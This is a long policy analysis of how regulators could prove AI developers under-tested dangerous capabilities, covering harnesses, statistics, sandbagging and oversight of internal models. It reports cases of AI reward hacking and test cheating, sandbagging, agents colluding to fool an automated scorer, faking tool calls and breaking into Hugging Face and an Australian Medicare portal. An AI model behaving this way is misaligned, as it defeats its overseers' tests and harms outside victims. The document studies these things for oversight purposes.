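Even with complete records, a regulator has to establish whether the developer tried hard enough. Suppose a verifier repeats the biology test with web search and ten attempts at each question, and the score rises from 48 to 75 per cent. This shows that the model can do more than the original test indicated, but to penalise the developer, the regulator must also prove that the developer should have run the stronger test.

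### Why a low score is only a lower bound

A model's score on a test of dangerous tasks is a lower bound on what it can do, as long as its successes were genuine. A model that fails a task with particular prompts, tools and a limited number of attempts may complete it later for somebody with a better setup.

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes how it tries to raise that bound in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Its testers can write prompts that encourage a model to plan, give it a command line or internet access, generate several answers and choose the best, or have copies of the model criticise one another. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more computation in training would have. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites an earlier METR finding that better elicitation made much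 more difference on certain agent tasks than a newer version of the model did.

Extra attempts alone can transform a result. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of success at each try, the chance that at least one of ten independent tries succeeds is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

Whether testers should report the 10 per cent success rate for one attempt or the 65 per cent rate for ten depends on the threat. A hacker can see which attempt opened the server, so the ten-attempt rate is realistic. A novice with ten different answers to a virology question may not know which is right, so a score that counts any correct answer among the ten would overstate the model's help.

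### How much the setup changed recent scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published the day OpenAI launched the model in September 2026, reports two sets of scores for GPT-6 Astra. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must work out without instructions. In the Standard harness, the model kept only the notes it chose to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, using features OpenAI had designed.

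| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The adapter cost less at every level of effort, so a developer that had tested only with the Standard harness could not have given cost as its reason for not using the adapter. More effort did not always raise the score. In the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little.

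ARC Prize publishes both figures because the Standard harness compares companies' models on equal terms, while the adapter shows what a model can do with its maker's own tools. A safety regulator mostly needs figures like the adapter's, since criminals have no reason to handicap a model. The two are easy to confuse. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with an older model's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness.

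The scoring rule can matter as much as the harness. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

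- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, METR's usual rule (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours)
- 71 hours if METR discards the attempts that involved cheating (13 to 11,400 hours)
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success

METR considers none of these figures robust. The shortest may understate what Sol can do, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. The longest is not a lower bound, because it counts tasks the model cheated on as successes. Two companies could report 11 hours and 270 hours from the same transcripts, and each could describe its figure accurately.

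A developer's expert witness would reply that setups usually matter much less than this. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models through three widely used coding harnesses. Switching harnesses typically changed the outcome of 13 per cent of the 45 hardest tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness with nothing changed. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that, across many benchmarks, changing the model moved scores about five times as much as changing the harness.

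Other comparisons have found large gaps between harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a coding benchmark on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 per cent in one harness and 34 per cent in another, and GPT-5 scored 46 and 12 per cent.

Faulty connections between the harness and the benchmark may explain part of the disagreement. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal connection and 73.4 per cent with a complete one. In their own experiments, a harness lost 8 to 9 points with one model, apparently because it did not continue answers that had reached the length limit. A similar fault cut off 40 answers in the biology example. Competent, working setups often seem to give similar results, but a badly configured one can hide most of a model's ability. A regulator therefore can't rely on general studies of harnesses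 and needs a re-test of the particular model.

### What a regulator has to prove

A case about weak elicitation has four steps, and a charge of false reporting adds a fifth.

| The regulator must prove that | Evidence in the biology example | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| The duty required more elicitation | The developer's framework, or the EU Code | The framework never mentioned web search, and the Code is voluntary |
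| The developer did less | The test record: one attempt, no search, a 512-token limit | Staff also explored the model informally, and found nothing worrying |
| A better method was known and affordable at the time | Published guidelines, the developer's earlier tests, the price of a re-test | The method came later; the regulator is judging with hindsight |
| The better test would have changed the safety conclusion | A re-test score of 75 per cent against a threshold of 60 | The re-test was unrealistic, the difference was chance, or other evidence showed that the risk was low |
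| The developer knew its statement was misleading, or was unreasonable to believe it | The engineer's warning and the drafts of the report | Everyone who approved the report believed it |

A good test record makes it fairly easy for the regulator to prove what the developer did. A company that claims to have explored the model informally should have transcripts of that work too, and a court may give little weight to impressions the company didn't record. The other steps in proving under-elicitation involve more judgment.

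### Finding a standard

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets the most detailed standard. A signatory must use "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation" and minimize the risk of under-elicitation. Its testers must be at least as good at elicitation as the people likely to misuse the model. They must also test the model with tools and software equivalent to those the company expects customers to use with it. A company that plans to sell its model with web search would struggle to justify a biology test that left out web search.

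The Code also suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Testers should have enough computing power to repeat runs, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and engineers to find software faults and refusals that lower the score. The 40 incomplete answers are such a fault, so the European regulator could, without re-running any tests, challenge the developer's failure to look for it.

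The Code's glossary weakens the defence that competitors test in the same way. It defines "best practice" as the methods that providers generally accept, and the state of the art as going beyond best practice. A signatory that only matched its rivals' testing may therefore have done too little.

The standard is still vague about attackers. The AI Security Institute points out that malicious users differ widely in technical skill, expert knowledge and computing resources, and the Code's drafters left signatories to decide which of these users matter for each risk. The Code is more precise in its provisions on protecting models from theft, which describe an outside attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. The AI Office could use that description for cyberattack tests, but nobody has agreed that it should. The Code's drafters urged the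 office to keep adding guidance as the technology changes, in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

The Code is voluntary, as the Future of Life Institute notes. To make a case against a provider that refused the Code, the Commission would have to argue from the Act's phrase "the state of the art" and use the Code as evidence of what the phrase meant in 2025.

Evaluators' published guidelines are useful evidence but a weaker standard, because they aren't binding. The AI Security Institute's checklist covers pilot studies, suitable baselines, tool use and fixing obvious failures. A regulator could use it to show that careful testers already took these steps. The developer would cite the same page in its defence, because the institute also calls elicitation "part science, part craft" there and says that methods often transfer poorly from one model to another.

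In the American states, the regulator depends on the developer's own promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation among the commitments that developers' policies share, but the commitment is phrased as an intention not to underestimate a model's capabilities, and an intention is hard to enforce. Anthropic's framework went further in November 2025 by including elicitation under attacker scenarios in its comprehensive evaluations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). Anthropic has since rewritten its framework, so a prosecutor would have to check which version applied on the day of the test.

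The European Code's elicitation standard could also become enforceable in California. METR (2025) has published a template framework that draws mainly on the Code. If a developer copied the standard into its SB 53 framework, the Attorney General could charge it with breaking that promise.

A developer's past practice may be the best evidence, because it shows what the company knew how to do and could afford. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers had reported about elicitation with the Code's requirements. Reported practices included flexible token limits in cyber evaluations and five attempts at each task in weapons evaluations. A company that allowed five attempts in 2025 and one in 2026 would have to explain the change. It might have a good reason, such as a more reliable model, but it could hardly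 claim that it didn't know about repeated attempts.

### Hindsight and affordability

By the time a case reaches court, testers will have had a year or more to learn how to get the best performance from the model. The developer will say, often correctly, that the regulator is judging its test by methods developed after the test was run.

Courts have long dealt with this problem in medicine. In *Roe v Minister of Health*, an English case from 1954, two patients had been paralysed in 1947 after an anaesthetic became contaminated through invisible cracks in its glass containers. The court found no negligence, because doctors did not know of that danger at the time. A regulator should likewise date every technique in its re-test and remove those discovered after the original test. In the biology example, it should run web search as it worked in March 2026 and leave out a harness that appeared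 in the autumn.

A defendant can be liable even if its whole profession did the same thing. In 1932 an American appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm, because its tugs lacked working radios that would have picked up the weather forecast. Few tug companies supplied radios then, but Judge Learned Hand ruled that an entire industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

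*Helling v. Carey*, decided in Washington State in 1974, is closer to under-elicitation because it concerned a failure to run a test. Eye doctors had not checked a young woman for glaucoma, and the profession did not routinely test patients under 40. The court still found the doctors negligent, since the test was cheap and harmless and would have caught the disease. Other American courts have rarely followed the decision, and usually let the medical profession set its own standard. English courts also defer to a responsible body of medical opinion, provided that the opinion is logical. Deferring to experts in this way would favor AI developers, since many leading experts on testing work for them or depend on them for access.

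Cost will often be a weak defence for question-and-answer tests. Ten attempts at 200 virology questions, each with the intended limit of 4,096 tokens, would produce at most

10 × 200 × 4,096 ≈ 8.2 million tokens

At a hypothetical price of $25 per million tokens, 8.2 million tokens would cost about $205. Web searches and staff time would add to that, but a company with revenue above $500 million could easily afford them. The defence that testing was too expensive is stronger for agent tasks that run for days, or for studies in which hundreds of people try laboratory work with and without the model's help.

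The developer's argument that it is being judged in hindsight is strongest when an outsider builds a much better harness after the release. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, argue that the duty to assess a system should fall on whoever controls it and can foresee its behaviour. They add that current rules do not clearly cover people who build harnesses around somebody else's model. Fining a developer for missing an invention that nobody could have predicted would be unfair. But a developer that offers its model to programmers expects them to build harnesses, and should allow for some improvement. Under the Code, signatories must include a safety margin for under-elicitation when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. If the biology developer had left no margin, the Commission could object without predicting any particular harness.

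### Three successes in ten

To show that better elicitation would have changed the conclusion, a regulator has to rule out luck as the reason for a different result. This is difficult for agent tests because each run is expensive, so testers do few of them. For example, Riegler and colleagues mention a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which an Anthropic model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts.

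Imagine that a developer reports 3 successes in 10 runs of some other cyberattack task, and that a regulator tries a stronger harness and gets 6 in 10. The success rate has doubled, which sounds damning. Fisher's exact test measures how easily chance could produce such a gap. It starts from the total of 9 successes in 20 runs and asks how often a random division of the runs into two groups of ten would put 3 or fewer successes in the developer's group:

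(25,200 + 5,400 + 450 + 10) ÷ 167,960 ≈ 0.185

The four numbers in brackets count the ways of getting 3, 2, 1 and 0 successes. An equally large gap in the other direction is just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.37. That is far above 0.05, the value below which scientists conventionally call a difference significant. With only ten runs on each side, the regulator would need 9 successes to reach significance, since even 8 would give a p-value of about 0.07.

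A larger experiment could settle the matter. If the true rates are 30 and 60 per cent, the number of runs needed on each side for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.3)² ≈ 39

So the regulator should plan for roughly 40 runs a side, or nearer 50 if it wants to use Fisher's test, which is slightly stricter. At the same proportions, 12 successes in 40 against 24 in 40 would give a p-value of about 0.01. The developer's side also has to grow from 10 runs to 40, so the regulator would have to repeat the original weak test as well as its own, on the same version of the model.

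Larger samples can also give inconclusive results. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports tests of how well four models followed banking conduct rules in five harnesses, with 156 cases for each pairing of model and harness. One model complied in 93.6 per cent of cases in one harness and 82.1 per cent in another. The evidence that harnesses affected the models differently was only suggestive (p = 0.07). Liu and Han calculate that with 45 tasks, testers would detect a gap of a dozen points only about half the time.

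The small sample also weakens the developer's case. Three successes in 10 runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent. If the developer's framework set the threshold for concern at 50 per cent, the developer could not have known from this test that the model was below it. A regulator may therefore do better to argue that the test was too small to support the developer's conclusion. It can prove this from the developer's own report. The Code lists large enough samples and adequate statistical power among the ways to show that a test is valid. An American prosecutor would need a similar promise in the developer's framework, or a public claim that the test had ruled out the danger.

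Courts do not always insist on statistical significance. Matrixx, which sold a cold remedy, had not told investors about reports that some users lost their sense of smell. It argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant, but in 2011 the US Supreme Court held unanimously that they could still be material to investors. A prosecutor could use similar reasoning against a developer that got 6 in 10 on its own stronger test but published only the 3 in 10 from the weaker one.

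In the biology example, the developer could not plausibly blame chance, because with 200 questions the gap between 48 and 75 per cent is almost six times its standard error. It would do better to argue that ten attempts exaggerate what a novice could learn, or to show that it had other grounds for thinking the risk low. If it had such grounds, a regulator that discredited the one test would not necessarily have discredited the developer's conclusion. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol contains an honest example of relying on other evidence. METR had no robust time horizon, but it still concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model could not fully automate AI research.

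### When the model itself underperforms

Sometimes a developer elicits a model carefully and still gets too low a score, because the model recognises the test and performs worse than it could. Researchers call this sandbagging when the model does it strategically. In such cases the developer has not hidden anything and may be as misled as the regulator.

According to the Associated Press, California's suit against OpenAI accuses the company of misleading the public and alleges that its models cheated on tasks and tried to deceive its monitors. A model's misconduct does not prove that its developer was dishonest, so the state will need separate evidence for each claim.

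Evaluators can often find signs of test awareness, but they can't yet rule it out. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment. It found the model's open misbehavior somewhat reassuring, because subtler problems might then be noticed too. It credited OpenAI with monitoring internal use widely and with not training the model to make its written reasoning look better. METR would worry more if a future model showed far fewer bad tendencies, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks evaluators can't determine this by testing a model before release and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

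METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR reports that OpenAI did not change any conclusion, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A prosecutor should consider that warning before relying on such a report to clear a developer of fault.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, tested detection in a controlled experiment. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones did. Further training on a correct example of the task restored the underperforming models' full performance. But it sometimes improved the other models too, so a higher score after training did not prove that a model had deliberately underperformed.

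That result is a bigger problem for researchers who want to detect sandbagging than for a regulator, who mainly needs to know what the model can do. Extra training gives a better estimate of the model's abilities, whether it was hiding one or needed practice. The Code already lists such training among the techniques signatories can use, and it requires them to minimise the risk of deception as well as under-elicitation. A court can fairly ask whether the developer took the precautions known at the time. If the developer did, and the ability still went undetected, it should normally escape a penalty. If its staff saw the model write that it was probably being tested but published the score without comment, the developer is at fault for ignoring the warning.

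Investigators may find few internal documents showing what staff had noticed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored seven of twelve companies zero for involving internal auditors. Without an auditor's report, the evidence may consist of chat messages like the engineer's, and if nobody kept those messages, a false-statement charge could fail on the good-faith defence.

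### Remedies that avoid proving intent

Legislators could make these cases easier to prove by requiring a minimum level of effort. For example, a rule might make developers test the version with the fewest safeguards, run each long agent task at least 40 times, and read every transcript in which the model stopped early. A regulator could then prove a violation from the test log, without having to show what anyone believed.

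Fixed minimums go out of date quickly, and companies may stop testing once they reach them. A minimum tied to the developer's own products would last longer. If a company sells its model with a particular harness, or uses that harness to advertise a benchmark score, it should use one at least as good in its safety tests. Under that rule, OpenAI could not have run a dangerous-capability test with the setup that scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 while promoting the one that scored 99.9 per cent. ARC-AGI-3 measures skill at games, so a weapons test might not show the same gap, but the rule would burden developers very little.

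Re-testing by the state can also protect the public. It is unfair to punish a developer for missing something that only a method invented after its test could reveal, but it is fair to use that method to find dangerous models. If a re-test finds that a model on sale gives serious help with biological weapons, the authorities should act even if the developer tested it properly. The European Commission can already obtain the access it needs for this, while California cannot under SB 53. However, a government team can under-elicit too. A reassuring re-test by an understaffed agency would also give only a lower bound on the model's capabilities, and the developer would certainly cite it in its defence.

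The law could also put the burden of proof on the developer, which would have to justify its setup. Under British workplace safety law, an employer charged with failing to do everything reasonably practicable must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. This approach fits AI testing well because the developer knows which harnesses it tried, what they cost and why it chose one. The Code goes part of the way by requiring signatories to keep a justification for the methods they rely on and show it to the AI Office on request. But even if the justification is poor, the Commission must still prove a breach of the Act.

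Completely reversing the burden of proof would be too harsh for a charge of false reporting, which is close to an accusation of dishonesty, so the state should still have to prove that charge. For the choice of setup, it seems reasonable to set a modest legal minimum and require developers to justify anything weaker than their best available harness. The company that reported 3 successes in 10 would have to explain why it stopped at ten runs, and the regulator would no longer need 80 runs of its own to show that the number was too small.

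## Checking tests of internally used and unreleased models

A regulator can re-test a model only if it knows the model exists. AI companies use many models they have not released, for jobs such as writing code, running experiments and helping to build the next model. Outsiders learn about a released model from its customers, from researchers who probe its public interface, and sometimes from its published weights, but they have none of these sources for a model used only inside the company.

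*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that companies often run internal models with fewer safeguards. Staff may use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request. They may also let it change the company's code, start training runs or direct other AI systems, which a customer's chatbot normally cannot do. Internal models may therefore be more able to do harm than released ones, and outsiders know less about them.

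In April 2025 Apollo Research published *AI Behind Closed Doors*, one of the first long studies of internal deployment. It warned that a company could automate its own AI research out of public view, and so lose control of its models or gain enormous power before anyone outside noticed. In November 2026 Ziosi and colleagues wrote that some hypothetical risks of frontier AI had become "serious, documented concerns". Their examples were software exploits and break-ins, not the hidden automation of research that Apollo had warned about.

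### When an unreleased model falls under the law

| Law | When a model counts as released | What the developer owes for a model it only uses internally | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | When a third party can use it, unless mainly to develop or evaluate it | A framework that covers internal use, confidential summaries, incident reports | What counts as "extensive" internal use |
| RAISE Act | Same | Same, and the company must register | Same, and whether the model has a link to New York |
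| EU AI Act | When the provider places it on the EU market | The systemic-risk duties, if internal use counts as placing it on the market | Whether internal use counts |

SB 53 treats a model as deployed if it has even one paying customer, but not if only the company's own employees use it, however many there are. The act has separate requirements for internal use. A large developer's framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to use a model "extensively internally", and must cover the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

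Kwon and Casper object that the act never defines "extensively". It could refer to the number of users, the hours of use, or how far the company relies on the results. A company could give a model to 40 engineers for six months and call this development. Unless the framework defined extensive use, the Attorney General would have difficulty proving that the company's use was extensive. These duties do not apply to a research model below the act's computing threshold, however the company uses it.

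New York's law leaves the same term undefined, and it would not cover a model that a company built and used only in California. New York officials learn from registration which companies to supervise, but not which internal models those companies have.

The AI Act is harder to apply to models used only internally. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Putting an AI system into service includes supplying it for the company's own use, but the Act's scope clause mentions general-purpose models only in connection with placing them on the market.

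Kwon and Casper address this gap with Recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market if the company builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. Companies usually connect an internal model to tools and infrastructure before staff can work with it, so on this reading the Act would cover most internal models in regular use. Kwon and Casper also think Article 2(6), which exempts systems made solely for scientific research, would not exempt a model that speeds up commercial development.

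The same recital weakens their argument by saying that the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that sorts expense claims would qualify for this exception. A model that writes most of a company's code is much harder to call inessential, and Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI generated about 90 per cent of Anthropic's code. But a company that used such a model only at its offices in California could argue that it had not put it into service in the EU.

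The Code of Practice asks signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but it applies only to models already within the Act's scope. A signatory must evaluate a model again after certain changes to its tools or to the computation used to train or run it, and must report serious incidents even if it never releases the model. It does not have to submit its detailed report, with test results, until it places the model on the market. Before then, the AI Office mainly receives the company's framework, which describes its procedures in general terms, so the office could know the company's policy on internal models but not what those models can do.

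### The confidential summaries in California

SB 53 does not specify what large developers must include in the internal-use summaries they send to the Office of Emergency Services. If the developer in the biology example had kept its model in-house, it could have reported that it had assessed one model for biological risk and found the risk acceptable, without naming the checkpoint or giving the score. The ban on misleading statements covers these summaries too, but officials who saw only that summary would have no reason to suspect a problem with the test.

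The office must restrict the summaries to staff with "a specific need to know". From January 2027 it will publish a yearly anonymised report on critical safety incidents, but the California Legislature did not require it to report on the summaries.

The act also expressly allows the office to pass incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor and other agencies, but that clause doesn't cover the internal-use summaries. The Attorney General could argue that he needs to know what the summaries contain, or subpoena the developer's own copy, but the act doesn't require the office to alert him to a worrying summary. New York's office must at least consider forwarding such summaries to the state's Attorney General.

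The timing of reports is another weakness. Kwon and Casper describe a company that assesses a model in January, then fine-tunes it every day and gives it new tools throughout February. By March the model may be able to do much more, but if the company considers each change immaterial, it need not report again until the next summary is due.

Stronger powers alone would not solve this. A federal bill introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and weights. Kwon and Casper point out that officials would first have to know which company to ask. The bill's main sanction, a ban on releasing a model without complying, would not threaten a company that never intended to release the model.

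### METR's investigation at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account of agents inside an AI company. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research work at its offices for a total of six days. They published their findings on 26 August.

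OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared service for installing software. Many had been given tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the benchmark, so they worked together to fool the automated scorer. METR concluded that the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while some press accounts had said they were stealing answers. They had already worked out how to generate the answers, but were trying to avoid being disqualified by a scorer that read their transcripts, a check OpenAI had never set up.

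OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI invited the team back and added 1,196 transcripts, which it had found with a simple search for agents that used the message board. METR then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. It estimated that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's relevant activity. A regulator could use the same method to check whether a company had handed over a representative set of logs.

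METR could not check several other things:

- OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May, and their later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure.
- The team could not run the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They also had to request data from OpenAI's systems and could not search those systems themselves.
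- The transcripts were so long that the team delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack. METR found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had lied.
- At least 96 transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had faked. Those METR found were small experiments, but it might have missed more sophisticated ones.

An internal agent may be able to alter the record of its own test, so a developer should keep a second log on a system that the agent cannot access.

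The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its response, so METR's silence on them cannot count in OpenAI's favour. A prosecutor would care most about these two subjects. METR had earlier called for investigations that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and test whether the planned fixes would work. Such investigations could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

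OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR says it marked any important redactions. It also admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its wording, though it stands by its conclusions. One reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates air crashes, with a law to compel companies if necessary. METR's experience supports this view, because it obtained a great deal only because OpenAI kept agreeing to its requests.

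### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics on a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was evaluating the model, which had been looking up answers about medical spending. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), relaying Guardian reporting, says the model used no password and made the server run instructions sent through a public reporting page. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

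OpenAI learned of the breach in mid-August, while reviewing old tests after the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site. By then the government had been unaware of the breach for 84 days, including about 26 after OpenAI discovered it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public two weeks later.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, Information Age reported in *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

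Four events give a rough idea of how long such conduct can stay hidden:

| Event | When it began | When OpenAI told outsiders | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsanctioned message boards in training | May 2026 | August 2026 | About three months |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September | 84 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 21 July | 10 days |
| New South Wales government website | Around the end of September | Within 48 hours, according to OpenAI | About two days |

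The delay was short when the victim noticed the attack, and about three months when OpenAI had to find the problem in its own records. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it was reviewing tests back to November 2025, so it might find an incident that had gone undetected for almost a year. These incidents were all eventually discovered, so they provide little evidence about those that never are.

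The New South Wales case suggests that a developer can shorten the delay considerably. OpenAI had begun monitoring models in real time during training, with an alarm for unauthorised internet use, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches in Australia. That is reassuring if the review was thorough, but outsiders cannot check whether it was.

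### Signals a regulator could use

| Signal | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on computing use | Large-scale use of AI to develop AI | A small group of dangerous agents, and what any model was doing |
| Network traces | Contact with outside servers | Conduct on the company's own network, and often who was responsible |
| Reports from victims | Break-ins that somebody noticed | Undetected break-ins, and dangerous abilities that have harmed nobody yet |
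| Incident duties before release | Events that the developer recognises as reportable | Weak tests, and events that the developer never detected |
| Standing outside access | Ordinary use, before anything goes wrong | Whatever the agreement excludes |
| Staff testimony | Skipped tests and ignored warnings | Problems that no employee noticed or would report |

California's expert panel wants developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The panel also proposes letting the state cap the use of AI in designing its own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state could hardly enforce such a cap without the computing figures.

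Suppose a company has 100,000 agents working for three months, each writing 50 tokens a second, on a model with 100 billion active parameters. They would use about 8 × 10^24 operations, or 8 per cent of the computing that defines a frontier model. Officials could notice that. The group that attacked Hugging Face would be much harder to see. If the agents in METR's roughly 1,300 transcripts had each written 20 million tokens on the same hypothetical model, they would have used

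1,300 × 2 × 10^7 × 2 × 10^11 ≈ 5 × 10^21 operations

That is about 1/20,000 of the same threshold. Officials can therefore use computing reports to see which companies rely heavily on internal models, but the reports would rarely reveal a particular incident.

Network traces and victims' reports are more specific, but they depend on someone detecting the incident. Albanese ordered an investigation into why government systems had missed the Medicare breach. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and it is not known how many had already noticed. A victim's logs may also show only a strange request from a rented server, not which AI company was behind it. Neither signal would reveal a badly run biology test, which leaves no trace outside the company.

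Incident-reporting duties could cover unreleased models without any change to the definition of deployment. California already requires its reporting form to record whether an incident involved internal use. The panel recommends wider reporting and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days. If such a rule had covered the Medicare breach and the deadline had run from discovery, officials would have learned of the breach in mid-August. The rule would not have shortened the 58 days before OpenAI knew, but the monitoring duty that OpenAI proposed in August would help shorten such delays.

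Standing access is the only one of these signals that lets outsiders watch normal operations, as METR's embedded team at Anthropic can, but the amount of data is a serious obstacle. OpenAI said its search for past incidents covered about 50 petabytes, used around 7,000 dedicated processors and cost more than $500,000 a day. No state office could repeat that, so examiners would have to choose random samples and make the company search the rest.

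Federal testing is a poor substitute because it is voluntary and would miss a model that a company never plans to release. The US government asks developers for access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the testing framework was confidential and that companies did not have to say whether they had taken part.

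A confidential register of internal models would make all these signals more useful. For each model in regular use, the company could record the hash of its weights, the number of users, the tools it can use and the date of its last risk assessment. If the register showed that a model with internet access had not been assessed since the spring, an official could ask for an up-to-date assessment.

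### The developers' case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information private. OpenAI withheld details of how it had trained the main model in the Hugging Face attack, and limited METR to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, to protect its intellectual property. The California Legislature exempted internal-use reports from public-records requests because their release could threaten public safety. A state office with details of every unreleased model would also attract hackers.

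The concern about research freedom is also reasonable. Researchers create many short-lived checkpoints, and safety teams deliberately train models to misbehave so they can study them. If a company had to assess and report every checkpoint and model, it might run fewer useful experiments.

None of this justifies keeping information from the regulator. METR's team read unredacted transcripts on OpenAI's premises and published a report that left out the sensitive parts, and government examiners could do the same. Short-lived experiments can be exempt from routine assessment until they gain internet access or staff start to rely on them, but the exemption should not cover incidents. The Hugging Face attack began in a test that OpenAI believed it had isolated, so a general exemption for testing would have applied to one of the year's most serious AI incidents.

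OpenAI now accepts part of this argument. Jason Kwon told the Australian inquiry that it was "better to inform, even with partial information", and said that the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues argue for giving the government more insight into automated AI research, provided that the rules impose little burden if the risks prove small and do not disadvantage cautious companies. A register would probably meet the first condition, since a well-run company should already know which models its staff use. The second is harder to meet, because a company that monitors its agents closely will find and report more incidents than one that does not. If a regulator treated a long list of reports as proof of carelessness, developers would have a reason to stop monitoring their agents.

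## Whistleblowers as a source of detection

When a company skips a safety test, cuts it short or rewrites the result, the only people who know may be the few who were supposed to run it. Outsiders see only the published summary, and a regulator with a subpoena can get only the records the company kept. Neither California nor New York requires developers to keep raw test transcripts. If a developer ran its biology test five times, filed the lowest score and deleted the other four runs, the memory of the staff who ran them may be the only evidence left. Insiders helped expose falsified tests at the drug maker Ranbaxy and the carmaker Daihatsu.

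### From a staff chat to a case

In the biology example, the engineer warned colleagues about the 40 cut-off answers before the company published its report in May. Suppose the engineer then decides to take the matter further.

He starts with the anonymous internal channel that SB 53 requires large frontier developers to have. If the company reruns the test and corrects its report, that solves the problem faster than any regulator could. But by July he has received two monthly updates saying the review is continuing, and the report is still online.

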